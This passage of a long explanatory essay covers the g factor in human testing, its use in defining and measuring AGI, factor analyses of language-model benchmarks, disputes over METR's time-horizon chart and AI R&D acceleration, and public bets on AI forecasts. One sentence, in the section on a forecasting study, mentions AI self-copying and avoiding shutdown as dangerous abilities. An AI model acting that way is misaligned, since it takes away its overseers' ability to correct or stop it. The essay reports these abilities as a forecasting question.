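The best-known critic of this tradition was the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), he accused its leading figures of two errors: treating intelligence as a single thing in the brain, and using one number to rank people by worth. His critics had some success in challenging the details. The psychologist John Carroll argued in 1995 that Gould had misunderstood factor analysis, the statistical method behind the single number. In 2011 a team of anthropologists remeasured about half of a nineteenth-century skull collection and found that its owner, Samuel Morton, had not skewed his measurements to fit his racial prejudices, contrary to Gould's claim. Other scholars then defended parts of Gould's case. Neither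 Carroll's argument nor the remeasurement supports Brigham's ranking.

### How a general factor comes out of a table

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, explained this. Statistically, *g* is a single factor that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different mental tests.

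Suppose that a large group of people take four tests and their scores correlate as follows, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Now assume that the tests have only one thing in common, a hidden factor, and let *a* be the correlation between a test and that factor, which statisticians call the test's loading. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and puzzles, and dividing by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles, leaves vocabulary's loading squared:

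*a*² = (0.56 × 0.48)/0.42 = 0.64

Vocabulary's loading is therefore 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for memory. These four loadings reproduce all six correlations in the table. For most tables, loadings calculated this way would not reproduce every correlation.

A squared loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, or about 44% on average. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual figure for human tests at 40 to 60%. Real scores never fit perfectly, so researchers use software to find the loadings that fit best. Many use principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation.

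In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, showed that the same pattern can arise without the single ability that the factor seems to represent. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small skills, and people who are good at one are no more likely to be good at another. Each test draws on a random selection of these skills, 640 for vocabulary, 490 for arithmetic, 360 for puzzles and 250 for memory. A person's score on a test is the sum of their levels on the skills it draws on.

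Vocabulary and arithmetic will share about 314 skills by chance. Their correlation is the number of skills they share divided by the geometric mean of the numbers each test uses, which is 314/√(640 × 490), or 0.56. The correlations for the other five pairs also match the table. Factor analysis would find the same g in this imaginary population as in one with a real general ability.

Krakauer therefore distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a real capacity that causes it. Psychometric g is very well established. Researchers have found it in many populations, and it predicts education, job performance and health. Factors from separately designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. All of this could be true in Thomson's imaginary population, where someone good at many small skills would do well on any broad set of tests, and probably at school.

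*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) suggests that researchers can avoid the difficulty by using g only as shorthand for how people perform across a set of tests. It also repeats an old complaint that intelligence testing is circular. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. The complaint is less serious when researchers check scores against outcomes other than tests, such as health.

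Psychologists have also disagreed about how many factors to count. In 1938, Louis Thurstone identified seven separate "primary mental abilities", including verbal fluency and perceptual speed. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) explains that a hierarchy can fit both Thurstone's and Spearman's views. Carroll built the standard hierarchy, now called the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, from a large survey of earlier factor analyses. It has g at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), nearly all the major IQ tests now follow it.

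### What AI researchers borrowed

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter collected dozens of published definitions of intelligence, many of them by psychologists, and wrote their own. As *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) quotes it, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also gave it a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ)

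Υ is the intelligence of an agent π. *V* is the reward the agent can expect to earn in an environment μ, and the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so an environment that needs 10 bits gets 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20. Nobody can calculate *K* in general, and its value depends on the programming language. The formula ranks all agents on one scale by definition, not because anyone found that agents good at one task tend to be good at others.

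*On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the AI researcher François Chollet, draws more on psychology. Chollet argued that a high benchmark score shows skill, which a developer can achieve with enough training data. He recommended psychologists' use of broad sets of tasks and probabilistic models, and introduced the ARC puzzles, which are meant to test how well a system handles problems it has not seen.

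The most controversial borrowing was in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper on GPT-4 that Microsoft researchers released in March 2023. The first version took its definition of intelligence from the 1994 statement. A later version replaced it with an informal definition based on reasoning, planning and learning from experience. The 1994 definition also includes all three, and none of them implies anything about race. The researchers could have found the same words in a source that did not defend *The Bell Curve*, so the citation is better evidence of how carefully they read the literature than of anything about GPT-4.

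*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, directly uses the structure of human IQ tests. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive breadth and depth of a well-educated adult. To measure this, Hendrycks and colleagues take the broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and adapt human tests of each one for AI. They chose the theory because they consider it the best-supported model of human intelligence. *AI Evaluation* (2014) had already pointed out that the theory's broad abilities roughly match the subfields of AI, such as reasoning, learning and perception.

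One problem with applying the theory to machines is that evidence about people can't show whether an adapted question measures the same thing in a language model. For example, a test of how many digits someone can hold in mind reveals a limit of human memory, but a language model can look back at the text. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists this problem among several open questions, along with whether a model's memory, tools and instructions are comparable with a person's.

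The other problem is how to combine the abilities. People with an extreme weakness in one broad ability usually struggle generally, while a model can be excellent at one and very poor at another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* compares different ways of averaging for this reason. If a model scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean is 18. A chart of progress towards AGI could therefore put the same model 50% or 18% of the way there, depending on the type of average, and human data don't settle which type to use.

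In 2020 Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that the methods of psychometrics, the science of mental testing, did not apply to assessing progress in AI. Epoch's index now uses one of those methods, item response theory.

### Do language models have a g factor?

Researchers have also run factor analyses on AI models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), by Ilić and Gignac, was an early example. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) repeated the exercise with newer data, and Krakauer followed a small group of models over time. Each analysis found one dominant factor:

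| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation the main factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 5 | 77% |

These shares are higher than the 40 to 60% usually found in people. One reason is that newer models are better at almost everything. Similarly, if you tested children aged five to fifteen, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary because both grow with age. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model fell above or below it. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. But a strong common factor remained,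 so models that score above the trend on one benchmark tend to score above it on the others.

That factor may have different causes from the human one. Most language models share a basic design and learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Developers also work at the same time on all the benchmarks they know their customers will look at. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, had higher general scores, though with diminishing returns. They concluded that the scores reflect achievement more than intelligence, because they found plenty of acquired knowledge but little evidence that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems.

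Krakauer argues that the factor is weakening. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, it accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks. That fell to 80% among seven models from the next six months, and to 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards, when developers began to release reasoning models. He concludes that AI is becoming more specialised, not more general.

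The evidence for this is thin. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the main factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm the split. The best models had also nearly reached the maximum score on some benchmarks, so the differences between their scores were small and noisy, which weakens correlations. When he kept the older models in the sample and added new ones in order of release, the main factor never accounted for less than 90% of the variation.

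He also reports that once he removed the main factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that general ability had been hiding trade-offs between specialised abilities. But the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. The remaining scores for each model must then sum to about zero, which produces an average correlation of about −0.25 between five benchmarks, whatever they measure. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with hard science questions, and programming with school arithmetic, which suggests that some models are relatively better at difficult reasoning and others at routine execution.

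### The charge that AI inherited eugenics

Cave's history is one basis for the charge of scientific racism. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make the more sweeping version of the charge in "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the same 2024 issue of *First Monday* as the study by Ahmed and colleagues. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven related movements, including transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to transcend human limits), effective altruism and longtermism. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined it while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics. The charge consists of three claims: that the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics, that the movement to build it still has eugenic attitudes, and that the concept of a single, rankable intelligence is flawed.

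Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the argument that a line of descent runs from Galton's followers through transhumanism to the people who set out to build AGI. The biologist Julian Huxley, a key figure in that line, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. Others trace the connection through mathematics. Just Tech's *Disabling Intelligences an Antidote to Eugenic AI* reviews a book in which Williams follows eugenic thinking through statistics into AI and examines what it does to disabled people.

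These links are real, but almost everyone who uses statistics shares them. METR fits its trend line by regression, a term that comes from Galton's study of how children's heights relate to their parents'. Researchers also routinely use regression to look for racial discrimination in lending or pay. Mental tests have had good uses too. Binet meant his to help struggling children, and doctors use later ones to assess brain injuries. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found lower IQ scores among children with more lead in their baby teeth, and such evidence helped to remove lead from petrol.

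Cave accepts that this history "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise". He wants people to notice the values that the word "intelligence" carries, not to stop using it. Globaia's notes on the Gebru and Torres paper add that many people who work on AI do not know about the ideologies it describes, and that the paper's claim is about the ideas behind the race to build AGI.

Higher scores among long-settled immigrants could have reflected familiarity with the test or a difference in ability, and Brigham chose ability, which suited his beliefs. Anyone interpreting a rise in AI benchmark scores faces a similar choice, because test material has often appeared in the models' training data.

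*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, makes the strongest claim about the present. It says that racism, sexism, ableism and other attitudes of twentieth-century eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. It also says that the movement's talk of "safety" helps it avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power.

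Cave offers some evidence for a narrower version of this claim. A 2015 study found that academic fields whose members believe success takes innate brilliance, including computer science, have fewer women and African Americans. Women also held only about one in five technical jobs at Google and Microsoft when he wrote. Cave suggests that proclaiming intelligence to be the source of everything valuable may put off women and African Americans. That is plausible, but he presents it as a hypothesis, and the study compares whole fields, so it can't show that the belief keeps people out. The small share of women in technical jobs is also weak evidence that the men in those jobs hold eugenic views. A survey of AGI researchers would test this more directly.

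Cave cites the AI scholar Kate Crawford's observation that the people warning most loudly about superintelligence are affluent white men. He suggests that they fear being ruled by something cleverer because their own privilege has long rested on a claim to superior intelligence. That might explain why some people find alarming forecasts compelling, but a forecaster's motives don't affect when an AI's time horizon reaches 167 hours.

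### Can one number describe intelligence?

The third claim, about the concept, matters more for forecasts. Gebru and Torres argue, in an abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that nobody can properly test AGI for safety because nobody has defined it. An engineer can test a bridge against the load it should carry, but a system that is supposed to do everything has no such specification. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that even "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies.

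Blili-Hamelin and colleagues focus on the choices made in defining AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which gives less importance to unpaid work. Other definitions leave out physical tasks, even though making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is no harder to score than an essay. Cave quotes the psychologist Ian Deary, who wrote an introduction to intelligence research, as saying that intelligence tests don't measure creativity, wisdom, leadership or altruism.

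*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes the objection that bears most directly on trend lines. A curve of rising intelligence assumes that all systems can be ranked from less to more intelligent. If one system is better than another at some tasks and worse at others, there may be no such ranking, and then the curve's axis can't represent intelligence. Doing very well on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, also doesn't guarantee ability on other kinds.

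The factor analyses are a partial answer because they cover only the kinds of task in the benchmarks. On those tasks, one ranking summarises language models better than g summarises people, so an index such as Epoch's captures most of the information in the scores.

METR's chart depends less on the concept of general intelligence, because nobody has to believe in it to accept that models can now do longer software tasks. Extrapolators also have to assume that untested abilities will rise along with the tested ones when they use that trend to forecast AI that can do most intellectual work, or when they compare points on a curve to schoolchildren, as Aschenbrenner did.

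Whether this happens depends on why the scores correlate. If there is a real general ability and training raises it, everything improves together. In Thomson's model, the gains can be uneven. Suppose a developer trains a system on the 360 small skills that the puzzle test uses, and each improves by the same amount. The memory test uses 250 skills, and about 90 of them will be among those 360, so its score per skill rises 36% as much as the puzzle test's. Performance on a job that needs none of the 360 doesn't improve. The correlations from before the training would be the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't use them to predict which will happen.

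METR reported that time horizons for software tasks were 40 to 100 times longer than those for using a computer by sight, a gap of between five and seven doublings. If a common ability raises both at the same rate, say one doubling every 131 days, computer use trails software by about two to two and a half years. If the two depend on mostly separate skills, the lag could be any length, and only repeated measurements of computer use would show how long it is.

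## Why do people draw opposite conclusions from the same curve?

In April 2025, METR added OpenAI's new models o3 and o4-mini to its chart and found that AI was improving even faster than METR had reported in March. People on social media soon predicted that AI would do a reasonable job on most messy hour-long mental tasks within a year. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the same chart's vertical axis "simply doesn't make much sense". A year and a half later, readers split in much the same way over a report that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed.

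### Objections to METR's chart

Marcus and Davis admired METR's tasks but rejected human time as a measure of a model's capability. The time needed to count the words in a passage depends mostly on the passage's length, and the time needed to answer a question depends on the question. They argued that one could probably build two reasonable sets of tasks on which GPT-4 scores 50%, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, which would make METR's figure of four minutes for GPT-4 arbitrary.

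Those two sets of tasks would give the same model horizons that differ by a factor of 40, or 5.3 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, that moves every forecast date by almost two years, and at 196 days by almost three. So the objection matters to anyone who wants a precise date. It matters less for the slope, which wouldn't change if new tasks multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor. METR's January 2026 revision didn't quite do that, since it lowered the horizons of the early GPT-4 models and raised GPT-5's. METR conceded much of the objection when it explained that it had updated its tasks "without having a rigid selection criteria" and wrote that the work had shown how important it is to define which tasks the chart is about.

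Marcus and Davis also asked where songwriting would go on the chart, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen spent years on "Hallelujah". METR could answer that it averages how long people take to do one specified task with a pass mark, and that writing a song isn't such a task. But that limits the chart to work with a pass mark, which was Marcus and Davis's other complaint. They said METR was careful about this limit in its paper but not in its social media posts.

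Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, in Transformer, criticised the human completion times behind the chart. METR recruited its engineers mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and it had only about three successful attempts for each HCAST task in the original chart. Witkin called it unscientific to generalise from so few people in one social circle. He also pointed out that METR paid by the hour, so slow workers earned more.

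Bonuses partly offset the incentive to work slowly for hourly pay. Anyone who succeeded got a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average completion time, and the fastest person got a further bonus of the full rate times that average. At $80 an hour on a task that averages four hours, someone who succeeds in eight hours earns $800, or $100 an hour. Someone who finishes first in three hours earns $720, or $240 an hour, and has five more hours for other work. But an engineer with no hope of finishing first still had a reason to work slowly.

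ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times barely change the doubling time. This is a fairly good reply to Witkin on the trend, but it fails if the bias grows with task length.

Witkin also worried about leaked answers. Of the 35 groups of HCAST tasks he could identify in the chart, 11 had public solutions and another ten had public questions. When METR dropped the public tasks from its newer suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, that drop delays a forecast by about three months.

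The most awkward figure Witkin cites comes from METR itself. METR rated its tasks for messiness, which includes things like unclear feedback and having to search for information. No model in the original study passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline, and that the chart would then have had less influence. His complaint about emphasis is fair, but a low score on messy tasks doesn't show how fast the score is rising, which is what matters for extrapolation.

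In spring 2026, people drew opposite conclusions from the same index when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after releasing Opus 4.6. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the rise in ECI score into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would extend it from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87, and called the advance "completely insane". Marcus cited the index to calm people down, because Mythos was not far off the ECI trend. Both can be right, because the first compares Mythos with Anthropic's previous model and the second compares it with the trend in the best models from all developers. A company can improve a lot on its previous model by going from slightly below the trend to slightly above it, without changing the trend much.

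Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but Epoch attributed it to reasoning models, which developers had been releasing since late 2024.

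Marcus accuses extrapolators of the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby can double its weight in its first four months, and if an eight-pound newborn kept doubling at that rate, it would weigh a trillion pounds by about age 12. We know this won't happen because we have seen adults. Nobody has seen where AI's growth ends, so the comparison is a good reason to expect the doubling to stop but doesn't help predict when. Marcus lists shortages of energy and chips, and problems that current methods may not be able to handle, but puts no dates on them.

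### November 2026

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, after studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In a passage thezvi quotes, METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team.

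Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the answer ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Catching up could explain some of that drop. If the frontier rises 14 points a year and a company that starts seven points behind draws level within the year, the company gains 21 points, 50% more than the frontier. It then has to slow down or take the lead. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks that much of the acceleration visible in Anthropic's public models came from catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growing spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the speed-up. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so its finding is compatible with theirs.

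Some extrapolators saw the report as an emergency. Mother Jones quotes *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, as writing that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate. Cotra, whose median forecast for transformative AI was 2050 when she wrote the biological anchors report, said that some of the evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. She also agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

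OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) came out on 18 November and gave alarmed readers much less support. OpenAI's own version of the index has been rising only about 17% faster than Epoch's. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing software for running models. OpenAI's researchers still valued the agents highly. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, and the heaviest tenth used $23,000 or more.

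Naam's workplace horizons, 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, look discouraging, but METR's formula for time horizons shows why another reader might find the OpenAI data exciting. The formula needs a single length for each group of tasks, so the calculation below uses the geometric middle of each range:

| | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
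|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which gives someone extrapolating the trend little reason to revise their forecast. The 80% horizon rose by less than a third in seven months, which would mean a doubling time of about a year and a half. Agents became much better at long tasks but, on this fit, hardly more reliable on short ones. These numbers are rough, because two groups of tasks are too few to determine the curve's shape and the 80% figures lie far outside the task lengths in the table.

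According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI also warned that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the models as the models improved. If staff handed over harder tasks, the success rates understate the improvement.

The workplace and benchmark estimates may also differ in level partly because the two organisations count different people's time. METR's revised suite puts GPT-6 Astra at about a working week at 50% success, roughly 18 times the two hours and 13 minutes in the table. Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times. If OpenAI's estimates assume people who know the company's code, that difference in speed would explain much of the gap, but not why the gap at 80% success is growing.

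### What the curve is evidence of

Much of the argument in both episodes is about what a score on checkable tasks shows. An extrapolator takes it as a sign of a wider ability that includes AI research, while a technical sceptic takes it as a sign only of success on checkable tasks, which developers can train for directly. This difference is enough to make two people who agreed beforehand disagree after seeing the same chart, without either making a mistake.

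Suppose two readers, Ana and Ben, both think there is a 30% chance that AI will do most of the research at some leading company by the end of 2028. They then see a steep curve, which both think was 90% likely to appear if the forecast is true. Ana thinks it was only 30% likely if the forecast is false. Ben puts that at 80%, because he expects developers to push up any score that a program can check.

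Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the forecast by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the forecast is true than if it is false. A 30% chance is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.9/0.3 = 3 | 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 |
| Odds after seeing the curve | 1.29 | 0.48 |
| Probability after seeing the curve | 56% | 33% |

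More evidence of the same kind pushes Ana and Ben further apart. A second curve that is independent of the first and equally informative takes Ana to 79% and Ben to 35%. To bring their estimates closer, someone would have to show how often steep curves appear when the wider ability isn't improving.

People also start with different probabilities. A reader who begins at 2% and accepts Ana's ratio of 3 reaches only 6%. Arguments about the burden of proof are largely about this starting point. Marcus puts the burden on people who expect the doubling to continue, Scott Alexander puts it on people who expect it to stop, and neither default is neutral. After METR's report, thezvi wrote that he had made only minor changes to his views because he had already made the major ones. He was surprised that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration.

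### Trust in the source

Readers of the November report had to judge evidence they couldn't see, because Anthropic had cut so much from METR's full version of about 100 pages. thezvi took METR to be hinting at a stronger case than the one it could publish. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones said the report was "missing too much". METR's own remarks don't fully support either reader. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both it and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put the evidence together.

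Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster.

The one comparison that outsiders can make suggests that Anthropic understated its progress in public, although one might suspect a company about to sell shares of exaggerating. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with what METR disclosed about the private one. In public, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high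 than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's independence can also be questioned. It takes no money from AI companies but depends on them for access. According to Mother Jones, one co-author of the report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. None of this shows that 1.9 is wrong, but Ben might reasonably lower his likelihood ratio a little further because of it. Ana could answer that METR's staff reported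 more acceleration than they had expected to find.

### Which mistake is worse

How a person acts on a forecast depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as on the probability. If a needless precaution does harm *F* and a missed warning does harm *M*, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of the danger is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). Suppose Ben thinks a missed warning would be four times as bad as a needless precaution. He should act above 20%, so his estimate of 33% is enough. Suppose Ana thinks a needless precaution would be twice as bad as a missed warning, perhaps because it would hand a few companies control of the technology. She should wait until 67%, so she shouldn't act yet, even though her estimate of 56% is higher than Ben's.

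Many people who worry about advanced AI think a missed warning could be fatal, so they readily accept a rough chart that might give a few months' notice. Marcus thinks there is "no need (yet?) to panic", which his critics sometimes hear as a claim that there is no danger. But it can be sensible to fear false alarms, because people may ignore a real emergency if forecasters keep announcing ones that don't arrive.

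### Ability and its spread through the economy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present the main alternative to forecasts of explosive change in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. Factories had electric motors long before they benefited much from them, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so a steep curve in AI's abilities doesn't imply that its effects will grow as quickly.

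If METR's time horizons reach a working month in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor can still expect hospitals and courts to change slowly. It is therefore hard to refute their view with a capability chart, though figures on adoption or output could do so.

Extrapolators reply that the process they fear depends on AI speeding up AI research, not on adoption by hospitals or courts, and that the companies doing this research can immediately adopt the AI they build. Adoption inside OpenAI has been quick. Its agents went from doing half a working day of work per researcher each day to 5.7 working days. But the agents' 25% success rate on software for running models, and Naam's 16 minutes, suggest that some of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe also occur inside AI companies. The disagreement about an intelligence explosion is therefore narrower than one about the whole economy, and a handful of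 companies hold most of the evidence.

### What only critics of quantification ask

These disputes are almost entirely among people who accept measurement. METR worries about its own task mix, Naam objects to missing evidence from Anthropic, and thezvi wants Congress to see the full report. They disagree about whether AI's ability is rising as fast as the scores, and they want better figures.

Critics of quantification ask why everyone argues about the speed of score gains, and that question would remain even if METR's 1.9 were exactly right. The figure leaves out the people who label the training data and those who live next to the data centres, and relying on it gives most of the authority in the debate to people who can produce or check such numbers. As with the Yavapai and the price of their land, a more accurate number doesn't answer the objection. The critics' question is about who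 gets to decide what happens before AI might do a month of work, and it has little bearing on when that will be. A forecaster who hears it as a technical objection to the chart will therefore find it weak.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tested whether long discussion would bring together people who disagreed about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants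 were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

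| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small changes in estimates had little to do with the arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out. One of the best questions for resolving the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage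 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

The sceptical and concerned groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so their disagreement probably didn't come from misunderstanding. They also gave almost the same probability to very capable AI this century, and their disagreement turned out to depend little on progress in many AI capabilities, so a steeper capability curve would have done little to resolve it. They disagreed about what such AI would do and how fast. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

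The study was small, and Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed, so it can't show how most readers of an AI chart would respond to argument. It was also about catastrophe by 2100, whereas people who disagree only about whether horizons will reach a month in 2027 will learn the answer much sooner and may converge more easily.

Both groups did share one highly informative crux, whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people trust their peers to change their minds only in response to new information. By late November 2026, Mother Jones was reporting that some observers who had been more sceptical of the alarming arguments had partly changed their minds.

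## Who has been right so far in public bets and scored forecasts?

People who disagree about AI sometimes agree on a test and a date to settle who is right. The usual model is a 1980 bet between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich. Simon bet that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would not rise over ten years. Ehrlich, who expected scarcity, lost and paid.

In 2002 Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly, two veterans of the technology press, founded Long Bets, a public register of bets whose first entry was about AI. Wired explained at the time that people tend to remember only the tiny fraction of predictions that come true, and that a register also includes the failures.

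### What a bet reveals

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, bet the economist Benjamin Moll that the United States will see explosive growth by the end of 2033. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill wins if real GDP per person in any quarter is at least 15% above the highest level reached up to a year earlier. Because growth is measured from that earlier peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only human beings count as population, whatever official statistics do by then.

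Someone who stakes *a* to win *b* breaks even on average if the event has probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). MacAskill stakes $10,000 to win $40,000, so his break-even probability is 10,000/50,000, or 20%. If he thinks the chance is 30%, he expects to gain 0.3 × $40,000 − 0.7 × $10,000 = $5,000. If Moll thinks it is 5%, he expects to gain 0.95 × $10,000 − 0.05 × $40,000 = $7,500. The bet therefore suggests that MacAskill's probability is above 20% and Moll's is below it, but it doesn't show by how much.

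Even this assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the winner in both futures. If an economic explosion made everyone so rich that a dollar mattered half as much, MacAskill would need a 33% chance of winning to break even. The terms adjust the stakes for inflation but not for this drop in how much a dollar matters. His winnings would go to a charity, probably one working on risks from AI, and nobody knows how useful a donation would be by then.

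### How to score a probability

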